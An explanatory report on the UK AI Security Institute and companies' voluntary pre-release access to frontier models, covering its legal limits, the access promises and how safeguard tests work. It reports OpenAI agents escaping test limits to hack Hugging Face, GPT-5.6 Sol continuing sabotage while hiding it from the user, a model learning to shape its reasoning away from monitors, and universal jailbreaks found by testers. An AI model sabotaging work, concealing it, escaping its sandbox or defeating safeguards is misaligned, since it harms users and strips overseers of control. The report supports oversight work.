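# What AI companies and the UK government gain from voluntary access to frontier models

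## The UK AI Security Institute and its lack of legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable artificial intelligence models for dangers to national security and public safety, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network, or escape its developer's control. They often test a model before its public release because developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, choose to give them access. No law requires companies to do so. AISI does not issue licences, and it has no power to demand access to a model or keep one off the market.

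On its website, the AI Security Institute describes its mission as helping governments to understand the risks of advanced AI scientifically. That mission does not include controlling those risks, and Britain has not yet given any other body that job for the most advanced models.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI began in the spring of 2023 as a small taskforce of officials, which Rishi Sunak's government modelled on Britain's Covid-19 vaccine unit. A month later, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised them by turning the conversation to risk, and got each of them to agree that the taskforce could test their companies' latest models before release. Sunak made the promise public that June. Until then, only the companies could run such tests, and they had a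 commercial reason to go ahead with a release whatever the results.

In November 2023, the same month as the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned the taskforce into an official body called the AI Safety Institute. The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, said the institute would examine and test new types of AI, and its findings would then inform the country's regulatory framework. AISI has since learned a good deal, but MPs concluded in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI.

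The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The minister responsible told the House of Commons that month that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit", which the minister described as serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister said that other teams handled freedom of speech and questions of bias or discrimination.

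The minister also said that these had always been the team's priorities, and that seems mostly right. A month before the change, TIME had described staff testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks. But the work has always been somewhat broader than the new name suggests. TIME also found AISI's researchers measuring how well models can manipulate people, and AISI's website still prominently features a large study of AI persuasion that its researchers published in *Science*.

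### Leadership, staff and money

AISI has two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) at the end of November. The rest of the senior team has changed a lot in 2026. Jade Leung, who helped to build AISI as its chief technology officer and also advised the prime minister on AI, gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons at the end of September and became vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), did not name a new chief technology officer. Ollie Ilott, a former director, had already moved to a larger post at the centre of government, which Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August.

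AISI has over 100 technical staff by its own count, some of them recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave much the same number in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Neither figure includes policy and administrative staff, so the full headcount must be higher. AISI pays less than the private sector, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts recruitment among AISI's successes and calls the technical staff its most critical asset.

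AISI started with £100 million of public funding, about ten times what its American counterpart had. In October 2026 the finance ministry promised "an additional £120 million", but the announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), did not specify how many years the sum covers or what it adds to, so it can't be treated as an annual budget. The same package included a separate government AI Biosecurity Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products AISI tests, will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models.

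### Which department runs AISI

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided that department's functions among other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Two days later, a Cabinet Office press release, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), described AISI's new location more precisely as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that combines the prime minister's own office with the core of the Cabinet Office.

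At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as "a research organisation within the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology". All the other evidence suggests that it is now part of the Cabinet Office. Narayan (2026) replied to a parliamentary committee from the Cabinet Office's address in Whitehall on 23 September, and the Cabinet Office announced Leung's new role the same day. Most likely, nobody has updated the website. But both July notices said the move would happen without giving a date, so officials may still have been completing the formal transfer in the autumn.

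The move also placed AISI alongside the AI Taskforce of 2026, which is unrelated to the taskforce of 2023. Ilott runs the new taskforce and the scientist Patrick Vallance chairs it. Its remit is to spread AI through public services and raise economic growth. Narayan leads that effort and is also the minister who speaks for the government on AI safety. A minister with both roles has reasons well beyond testing to want the companies' cooperation. TIME described the same incentive in the previous government, which hoped the AI industry would help a struggling economy and was reluctant to antagonise the industry's leaders.

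### What AISI tests, and when

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A model that counted as frontier in 2024 would not count now. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a letter, so its developer cannot list in advance everything it might do. A model runs on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Most leading American companies closely guard the weights of their best models and let customers use the models only over the internet. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights for anyone to download, and after that nobody can withdraw the model.

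Safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests and add separate filters that check prompts and responses. Users can sometimes get round both with a cleverly worded prompt, called a jailbreak. When British and American government testers examined a version of Anthropic's Claude in 2024, they found that jailbreaks could "routinely" defeat its safeguards. Safeguards also make testing harder. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the tester learns that the safeguard worked, but not whether the model could have given a correct explanation without it. Testers may therefore ask for a reduced-safeguard version, which has some or all of the protections removed.

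Pre-deployment testing takes place before a company releases a model to customers or the public, so a fault that testers find can still change what the public receives. But the company's own staff and automated systems may already have been running the model for some time before outside testers see it, and harm can start during that internal use. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the science committee to Narayan, raised a case from July 2026 in which several OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent the hack.

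When a company releases a frontier model, it normally publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's capabilities, the tests run on it and the risks the company sees. The public most often learns about AISI's tests from system cards, but the company writes the card and decides what to put in it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed AISI's early tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their launch documents. AISI's test of Google's Gemini Ultra became public only when three people with knowledge of it spoke to TIME.

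### What "voluntary" means in law

Ministers created AISI as a unit within a government department, without an Act of Parliament. It can work with any company that agrees, but it cannot compel a company to cooperate. To do that, a British department would need a statutory power, meaning one conferred by an Act, and no Act gives AISI one.

Suppose a company plans to release a new model in two weeks, and AISI asks for access. The company may agree, offer only three days of access, provide the model with every safeguard switched on, or refuse. If the testers find something alarming, they can tell the company and ministers, but they cannot order a delay. The company may fix the problem, or judge it tolerable and release the model on schedule. None of these choices breaks a statute. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report likewise says that voluntary cooperation does not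 guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action "when public and company safety assessments differ".

Written agreements do little to change AISI's lack of legal powers. For example, AISI has a memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. A memorandum of this kind is a signed statement of how two parties intend to cooperate, and it usually creates no legal obligation. A company that withdrew from one would face awkward questions, probably from ministers and journalists, but would not be taken to court.

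British officials learned early that they could insist on little. In the 2023 negotiations, they asked the companies for their models' weights. The companies refused outright because the weights are their most valuable property and other governments would soon have wanted the same. The officials dropped the request once it became clear that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and some conceded in private that asking had been a mistake. AISI has more need to worry about its relationships with the companies than a body with statutory powers would. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME in 2025.

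A foreign government can also interrupt AISI's access, even if the company itself has not changed its mind. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and complying would not have broken British law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

AI companies are still subject to ordinary British criminal and civil law, and Narayan has pointed to the ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. But no law requires developers to show the state a frontier model before release, or gives the state the power to act on what it finds. The government has not ruled out legislation on frontier AI, and in October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

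AISI does not certify any model as safe, and at present it could not. Tests can reveal dangers, but, as Irving told TIME, the science is too weak for a clean result to rule out every risk. A legal right to demand models would give the testers more to examine, but it would not make a clean result much more reliable.

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US government set up CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, at about the same time as AISI. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for pre-release access to their models. It also tested models jointly with AISI.

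### The exchange in outline

Since cooperation is voluntary, both sides must expect to gain something from it. The government's public case is that both gain safer products, and Computer Weekly quoted Narayan on working directly with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but that count doesn't show how many the companies fixed. Inside AISI, the argument has been more about the state's own competence. In a blog post that TIME quoted, Leung and Ilott wrote that testing gives governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene". TIME also reported a much less flattering view of AISI as "a taxpayer-funded helper to several multibillion-dollar companies".

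The entries below are claims and expectations that the evidence may or may not bear out.

| | Gives | Hopes to get | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Early access to an unreleased model; staff time; sometimes a reduced-safeguard version | Expert testing at public expense; warning of faults before release; a better reputation; goodwill from ministers who could regulate it | Leaks of valuable secrets; unwelcome findings or a delayed launch; similar demands from other governments |
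| **UK government** | Skilled testers and public money; discretion about what it finds | Early knowledge of what new models can do; fixes to dangerous faults; evidence for future laws; some influence over developers | Loss of access if it offends a company or if Washington objects; lending its name to a product it cannot certify; softening its judgements to stay welcome |

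## The 2023 access promises and what companies delivered

The access that companies give AISI goes back to 12 June 2023, when Sunak announced in one sentence of *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models, to be used for research and safety. He said the access would help to build better evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do, and help the government understand the opportunities and risks.

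### What "early or priority access" left open

Sunak didn't say which models the companies would share, or when. "Models" could mean every new release, or one or two that a company picked for the purpose. The promise was for "early or priority access", so a company could keep it without showing officials anything before the public saw it. OpenAI, which had been selling access to GPT-4 since March 2023, could have done this by moving British officials to the front of the queue for that product.

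The speech also did not specify how deep the access would go or whether testers would get a version of the model with reduced safeguards. It left open how many days testers would have with each model and how many years the companies meant to continue the arrangement.

The stated purpose was also fairly modest. A company could help a new government team build better evaluations using last year's model, without letting it examine each product before launch. TIME later reported that the three chief executives had agreed at the Downing Street meeting to tests of their latest models before release, which is a bigger promise than the one Sunak announced. The meeting was on 24 May, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), less than three weeks before the speech. Perhaps the chief executives went further in private than their companies wanted to go in public,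 or perhaps people remembered them, two years later, as having promised more than they did.

A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

### What companies agreed to at Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley summit gave Sunak another chance to settle the terms. On its second day, 2 November 2023, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met AI executives to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) came out of that meeting. It is a chair's statement, the host's record of what participants "recognised" and "acknowledged", and it is not a contract and has no signatures. The companies it names are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

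These participants recognised the importance of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They agreed that models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and made developers responsible for devising and running safety tests. Governments accepted an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", but for models "developed within their countries". Nearly all the models that AISI wanted to see came from American companies, so this wording made the US government responsible first. The statement also protected the responsibilities of governments in countries where companies deploy the models, which would include Britain, but it gave those governments no right to see anything. No company undertook in the statement to give AISI a model.

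Sunak's government described the outcome much more strongly. In its press release from the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak called it a "historic agreement" to test models "before and after they are released". The release also quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was excited about the new institute, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned handing over a model. UKTN (2023) reported Sunak's claim that the companies at the summit had granted Britain "privileged access" to their technology, and added that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) correctly called it non-binding.

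Accounts differ even on how many companies were involved. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the summit for Sunak, announced an agreement with eight. Infosecurity Magazine's list of the eight counted Google and Google DeepMind separately and left out xAI. However, the chair's statement includes xAI, and Sunak had named it among the companies granting access. This confusion would have been unlikely if there had been a document for companies to sign.

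Companies did make commitments in their own names at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

Three of its paragraphs bear on outside testing:

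- Paragraph I commits companies to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it. They should consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate", such as independent testers, "their home governments, and other bodies their governments deem appropriate".
- Paragraph VII commits them to be open with the public about how they carry out the commitments, unless that would increase risk or give away commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the fuller details with trusted actors, including home governments, again "as appropriate".
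- Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models.

The text defines a home government as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, that is the United States. AISI could still count as one of the "other bodies", but that phrase most naturally means that the American government decides which bodies are appropriate. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the signatory was Google, and *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) accordingly treats the United States as Google's home government.

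The Seoul text was far firmer about the companies' own conduct. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But a company could meet paragraph VIII by explaining that no government had tested its model.

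### The dispute over access in 2024

Companies and officials had already disagreed about what the Bletchley promises meant by the time of the Seoul summit. In February 2024, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that the companies wanted AISI to move faster, and to tell them how long its tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a fault. These were reasonable questions for companies planning product launches, and they show that nobody had agreed the basic terms three months after Bletchley.

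Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, answered that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. In a reply quoted in MSPowerUser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, the government said that AISI would share its findings with developers "as appropriate" and that, where it found risks, the government would "expect" the developer to act before launch. The reply quoted there did not cover how long testing would take. Google DeepMind acknowledged working with AISI, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

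By then, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) had started pre-deployment testing, according to its third progress report. A summary by the trade association techUK, *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, linked this testing to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Citing the Financial Times, a news item from the same month, *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, reported that AISI had access to Gemini Ultra before Google released it. That fits what TIME's sources said a year later about AISI testing the model.

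In late April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The three were OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Four people close to the matter told Politico that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without having given AISI access. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a British test. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company was working with AISI on how such testing might work, and called it "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

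Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the American institute. This is a fair practical point, since twenty governments with different testing schedules could delay any launch. It also fits the Bletchley wording, which gave each government the models developed in its own country. But the argument would have been more convincing if Meta had been giving its models to the American institute. That institute signed its first access agreements four months after Clegg's remarks, with OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta.

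A participant in an online discussion among AI safety researchers wrote that people at AISI, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called Politico's story "very wrong". These people reportedly said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release, but that they could not give details about models that were still secret. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it is weak evidence against the on-the-record statements by Clark and Clegg.

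Both accounts may be partly right. AISI tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and that work could well have been under way, or at least arranged, in late April. Politico would then have been correct about Claude 3, and AISI's staff would have been annoyed by a story they knew was out of date but could not correct. The question remains open for OpenAI because both the report and the denial relied on anonymous sources. Nobody seems to have contested the report's claim about Meta.

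Computer Weekly asked the responsible department about the missing access and whether voluntary commitments were enough. The department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

### Three tests before release

According to Anthropic's launch material, quoted in the online commentary *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, AISI tested a "near-final model" in June 2024 and passed its results to the American institute. The commentator suspected that the access was shallow. Anthropic's document described methods for getting the model to answer without refusing as internal research techniques, which suggests that outside testers did not have them. This inference rests on what Anthropic left out, but it is reasonable. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let external testers turn its safety filters down or off. Two companies could therefore both claim to give access before release while providing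 very different kinds of access.

The best-documented cases from the early period are the two joint tests with the American institute that followed. The institute's parent body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published accounts of both. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the two institutes examined the model's abilities in biology, cyber security and software development, and the strength of its safeguards, during "a limited period of pre-deployment access". They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint test.

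OpenAI's o1 came next, on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* again describes limited access and findings delivered before the launch, though this time the institutes did not report on safeguards. It also shows a drawback of early access, since the model tested may not have been quite the one customers would get. The version OpenAI supplied had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to change their prompts and add simple mechanisms to help it recover from errors. It solved 36% of AISI's "apprentice" level cyber security tasks, against 46% for the best comparison model. The institutes warned that a version better adapted to using tools might have done better on many of the tests.

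The institutes did not disclose in either report how many days they had. They called their findings preliminary and wrote that more time could have changed the conclusions. The results became public four weeks after Claude's launch and 13 days after o1's.

Still, by the end of 2024, eighteen months after Sunak's speech, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each given AISI at least one important model before releasing it.

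### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google departed from this pattern on 25 March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It claimed that the model beat its rivals by "meaningful margins". Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a report would come with the finished product. But Google had already made the model available to all its free users.

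Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether AISI or the American institute had tested the model. A spokesperson described internal pre-release tests but did not answer the question, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to AISI. Google published a short model card (its name for a system card) on 16 April. On 28 April it added fuller results and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

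At the end of August, 60 parliamentarians signed *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. The list later grew to 63, including members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The signatories accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, publish a timeline for its future safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with the dates of their tests.

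A Google DeepMind spokesperson denied any breach. "Our models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by U.K. AISI", the spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, and Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". TIME, which had seen the letter before publication, learned that Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. Without that detail, readers of the spokesperson's statement would probably assume that AISI had tested the model before its release.

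The two replies are compatible if one accepts Google's description of the March release as experimental, because the "development process" would then still have been going on when AISI received the model. The signatories had criticized this use of "experimental", and it is hard to defend for a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* alleges that Google breached the spirit of paragraph I of its Seoul commitments and breached paragraph VIII outright. Google has a decent defence on paragraph I, because it says it assessed the risks itself before release, and the text lets the company decide when outside results are "appropriate". Its case on paragraph VIII is weaker. Explaining AISI's role is meant to help people judge a model while they are deciding whether to trust it, but Google ignored a direct question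 on the subject in April and gave its explanation in August, five months late and to a magazine. Some of its defenders have pointed out that the commitments set no deadline for publishing, but an explanation that late does not keep the promise in any useful sense.

The letter did not accuse Google of failing to give AISI the model in time, because the signatories didn't yet know it had. That failure was more serious for AISI, which could no longer influence what Google released, but the Seoul text contains no promise to give AISI timely access.

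Some companies were less transparent than Google. TIME noted that xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, and that OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research 22 days late. Nolan recalled that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it said the model was "not a frontier model". Like calling a release experimental, this lets the company decide whether its own promise applies.

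Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was not the first major model to reach the public without an earlier British test, although some reports in the autumn of 2026 called it the first that a company had withheld from AISI. AISI did not get Gemini 2.5 Pro before release either, and if Politico was right, Claude 3 was an earlier example. Mythos 5.1 may have been the first model withheld at another government's request, because the American government had asked Anthropic to hold it back. Nothing public suggests that any government asked Google to delay access to Gemini, or that AISI requested the model and was refused.

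### The record up to August 2026

Access seems to have become more regular after the Gemini dispute, though the evidence comes largely from a minister. In October 2025, Narayan (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI had tested more than 30 models. The figure combines tests before and after release, and the government does not say which models it covers. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, has a section on testing by AISI, so AISI probably had access before the launch.

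Narayan went further before the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026. In the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), even Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, started from the belief that AISI was not testing any of the leading companies' models before release. Narayan replied that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Maynard asked whether that meant all their models. "I do not know about the first generation of models," Narayan answered, but for recent ones AISI had evaluated "all the core frontier models" from the three companies.

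This is the strongest official statement so far. Ministers take a risk if they mislead a committee, and Narayan offered to send the MPs further detail. But "recent" and "core" are vague. The minister named no models, so one can only presume that the answer covers Gemini 3, which Google released in November 2025. The statement would also still be true if a company released a cheaper or more specialised model without AISI seeing it.

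Maynard then questioned the quality of the access, telling the minister that AISI had been unable to verify "the effectiveness of the final configuration" of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Maynard added that AISI had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, versions of one model with stronger and weaker safeguards, after "a compressed testing window". Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, pointing to their system cards. Narayan later told the committee that AISI gets a first look "well before deployment", but did not directly address the compressed window. AISI may well see some models long before deployment and others only shortly before.

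The table lists the cases with public evidence. "Not disclosed" means that neither the company nor the government appears to have made the information public.

| Company | Model | Date of release | Did AISI have access before release? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini Ultra | February 2024 | Yes, according to press reports | *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models* |
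| Anthropic | Claude 3 | March 2024 | No, according to Politico | Politico |
| Meta | Models due in spring 2024 | Spring 2024 | Not by late April | Politico, relayed by Computer Weekly |
| OpenAI | Models due in spring 2024 | Spring 2024 | Not by late April, though an anonymous account disputes the report | Politico, relayed by Computer Weekly |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Yes, to a near-final version | *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* |
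| Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | Yes, for a limited period | NIST |
| OpenAI | o1 | 5 December 2024 | Yes, for a limited period | NIST |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | No, only afterwards | TIME |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | Not disclosed; no safety report by late August 2025 | TIME |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Probably, since the system card covers AISI's tests | Anthropic |
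| Google | Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Probably, if the minister's general statement includes it | Business and Trade Committee |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Before July 2026 | Yes, on the minister's account; an MP said that AISI could not verify the final configuration | Business and Trade Committee |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Before July 2026 | Yes, on the minister's account; an MP said that the testing window was compressed | Business and Trade Committee |

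The three companies Sunak named in his speech account for most of the table and every confirmed case of early access. Narayan did not mention Meta, Microsoft or xAI among the companies that give early access, although all three attended the Bletchley summit and signed the Seoul commitments.

### Whether companies kept the promise

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic kept the promise of June 2023 as literally worded. Each gave AISI early access to models, and the minister's evidence suggests that by the summer of 2026 they were doing so for all their most important releases. But the promise was easy to keep. Sunak announced access to "models", so a company that had shared one model could withhold the next without breaking it. Only a company that never gave any access would clearly have broken the promise. OpenAI may not have given any by April 2024, but even then it could have replied that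 nobody had set a date.

After Bletchley, Sunak and Hogarth described the stronger promise, that governments would test new models before release. The companies fell short of this promise, most clearly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They can fairly object that they never agreed to it, since the chair's statement contains no such undertaking. As the prime minister closing the summit, Sunak had a strong incentive to make the outcome sound firmer than it was.

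That objection would be stronger if the companies had corrected him. Hassabis and Amodei put their names to quotations in the press release announcing the "historic agreement", and officials kept repeating that companies had agreed to tests before release. The companies benefited from looking cooperative and seem not to have corrected the misunderstanding, though contradicting a prime minister in public would have been awkward while they were negotiating the terms of access, and they can't be responsible for everything politicians claim about them. Google knew in March 2025 that people expected AISI to see its models before release, because it had let AISI do so in the past.

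## How a pre-release test works and what companies learn from it

AISI tests unreleased models in several ways. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as how much of a cyber attack it can carry out without human help. Other tests check for bad behaviour that nobody asked for, such as cheating on a task or sabotaging it. In safeguard tests, AISI's staff act as attackers and try to get past the model's safeguards, which the industry calls red-teaming.

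Safeguard tests give companies the most direct technical benefit because they reveal faults that a company can fix. The best evidence comes from two accounts dated 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Both companies had an interest in presenting the work as a success, and they decided what to leave out. But AISI welcomed the accounts in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and confirmed that the companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

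### Agreeing on the scope

Before testing starts, the company and AISI have to agree on which dangers to examine and what would count as a successful attack. The 2025 tests of OpenAI's safeguards covered biological misuse, as defined in OpenAI's policies. OpenAI also supplied the specific requests that testers tried to get answered, according to *ChatGPT agent*, its July 2025 system card for a product that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer.

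Working from the company's list makes it easy to agree on whether an attack succeeded, but the safeguards could pass the test and still let through something dangerous that the company had not thought to forbid. OpenAI acknowledged that its policy boundaries sometimes conflict with experts' assessments.

The testers mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI concentrates on these because it expects someone trying to make a biological weapon to need a model's help for weeks or months. A trick that extracts one forbidden answer would be much less useful to that person.

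Neither company limited the testing to a single launch. AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, starting with o3, an older model with an earlier set of protections. The universal jailbreaks it found also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. Companies reuse much of their safeguard design from one model to the next, so testers can do useful work before the new model is ready.

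### What testers can see and change

The company then gives the testers a way to use the model. AISI does not normally hold a copy of the weights, so the model presumably stays on the company's computers and the testers reach it remotely. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, sort access of this kind into three levels:

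- With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the model's raw reasoning, and sometimes the ability to adjust the model.
- White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the training data and the internal design documents.

AISI's access in the published cases falls mostly in the middle. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes it as "extensive grey box access". That covers several kinds of access, and each lets testers find something they would probably miss otherwise.

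| What the company provides | What it helps testers find |
|---|---|
| The whole product with every safeguard on | Gaps between the parts of the system, and whether an outsider could really get through |
| A reduced-safeguard version | What the model could do for someone who got past its protections |
| The option to switch off single protections | Weak layers that another layer would have covered for |
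| Live signals from the filters | How close a failed attack came to working |
| The filter's written reasoning and the policy text | Why the filter let a request through |
| The model's own written reasoning | Cheating or sabotage that its messages leave out |

The level of access can change during a safeguard test. Anthropic supplied versions of its Claude models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model, then adapt it to stronger defences.

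The reduced-safeguard version also lets testers check how a jailbreak affects a model's abilities. A jailbreak can make a model less competent, and so less dangerous than it looks. OpenAI made this comparison for an attack that its own automated search had found on GPT-5.6. With the safeguards' blocking turned off, the model succeeded on 83.0% of a set of cyber security tasks under the attack and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance on those tasks.

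Filters are easier to attack when testers can see them working. An ordinary user learns only that the system blocked a request. Anthropic let the government testers see its filters' scores, so they could tell whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to success. One of OpenAI's filters is a model that writes out its reasoning before classifying an answer as safe or unsafe. AISI could read that reasoning, along with OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and look for mistakes in either.

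Access to a model's reasoning matters most when testers are looking for deception. In one test, AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, partway through AI safety research where sabotage had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those runs, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but did not disclose it to the user. A tester who saw only its messages would have had to notice the damage in the work itself. AISI did not have the full reasoning of the two older OpenAI models it used for comparison, so it could not say with much confidence whether GPT-5.6 Sol was better or worse.

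This kind of access may be losing some of its value. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. For reasoning of similar length, Astra followed instructions about how to shape it in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to check a model's behaviour that do not depend on reading its reasoning. If those involve the model's internal workings, AISI will need deeper access to learn what it could previously learn by reading the reasoning.

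### How long the tests last

AISI worked on OpenAI's biological safeguards from May 2025 until the company released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI responded to AISI's findings by building custom versions of its system for AISI to test. Anthropic describes daily contact with the government testers during critical phases, but gives no dates.

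OpenAI's dates cover the whole collaboration, so they don't show how long AISI had with a near-final version of either product. OpenAI also didn't publish the dates of AISI's tests of GPT-5.6. It has disclosed more about private testers. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks on ChatGPT Agent. Four private organisations started testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June 2026, more than a month before OpenAI published the system card on 9 July.

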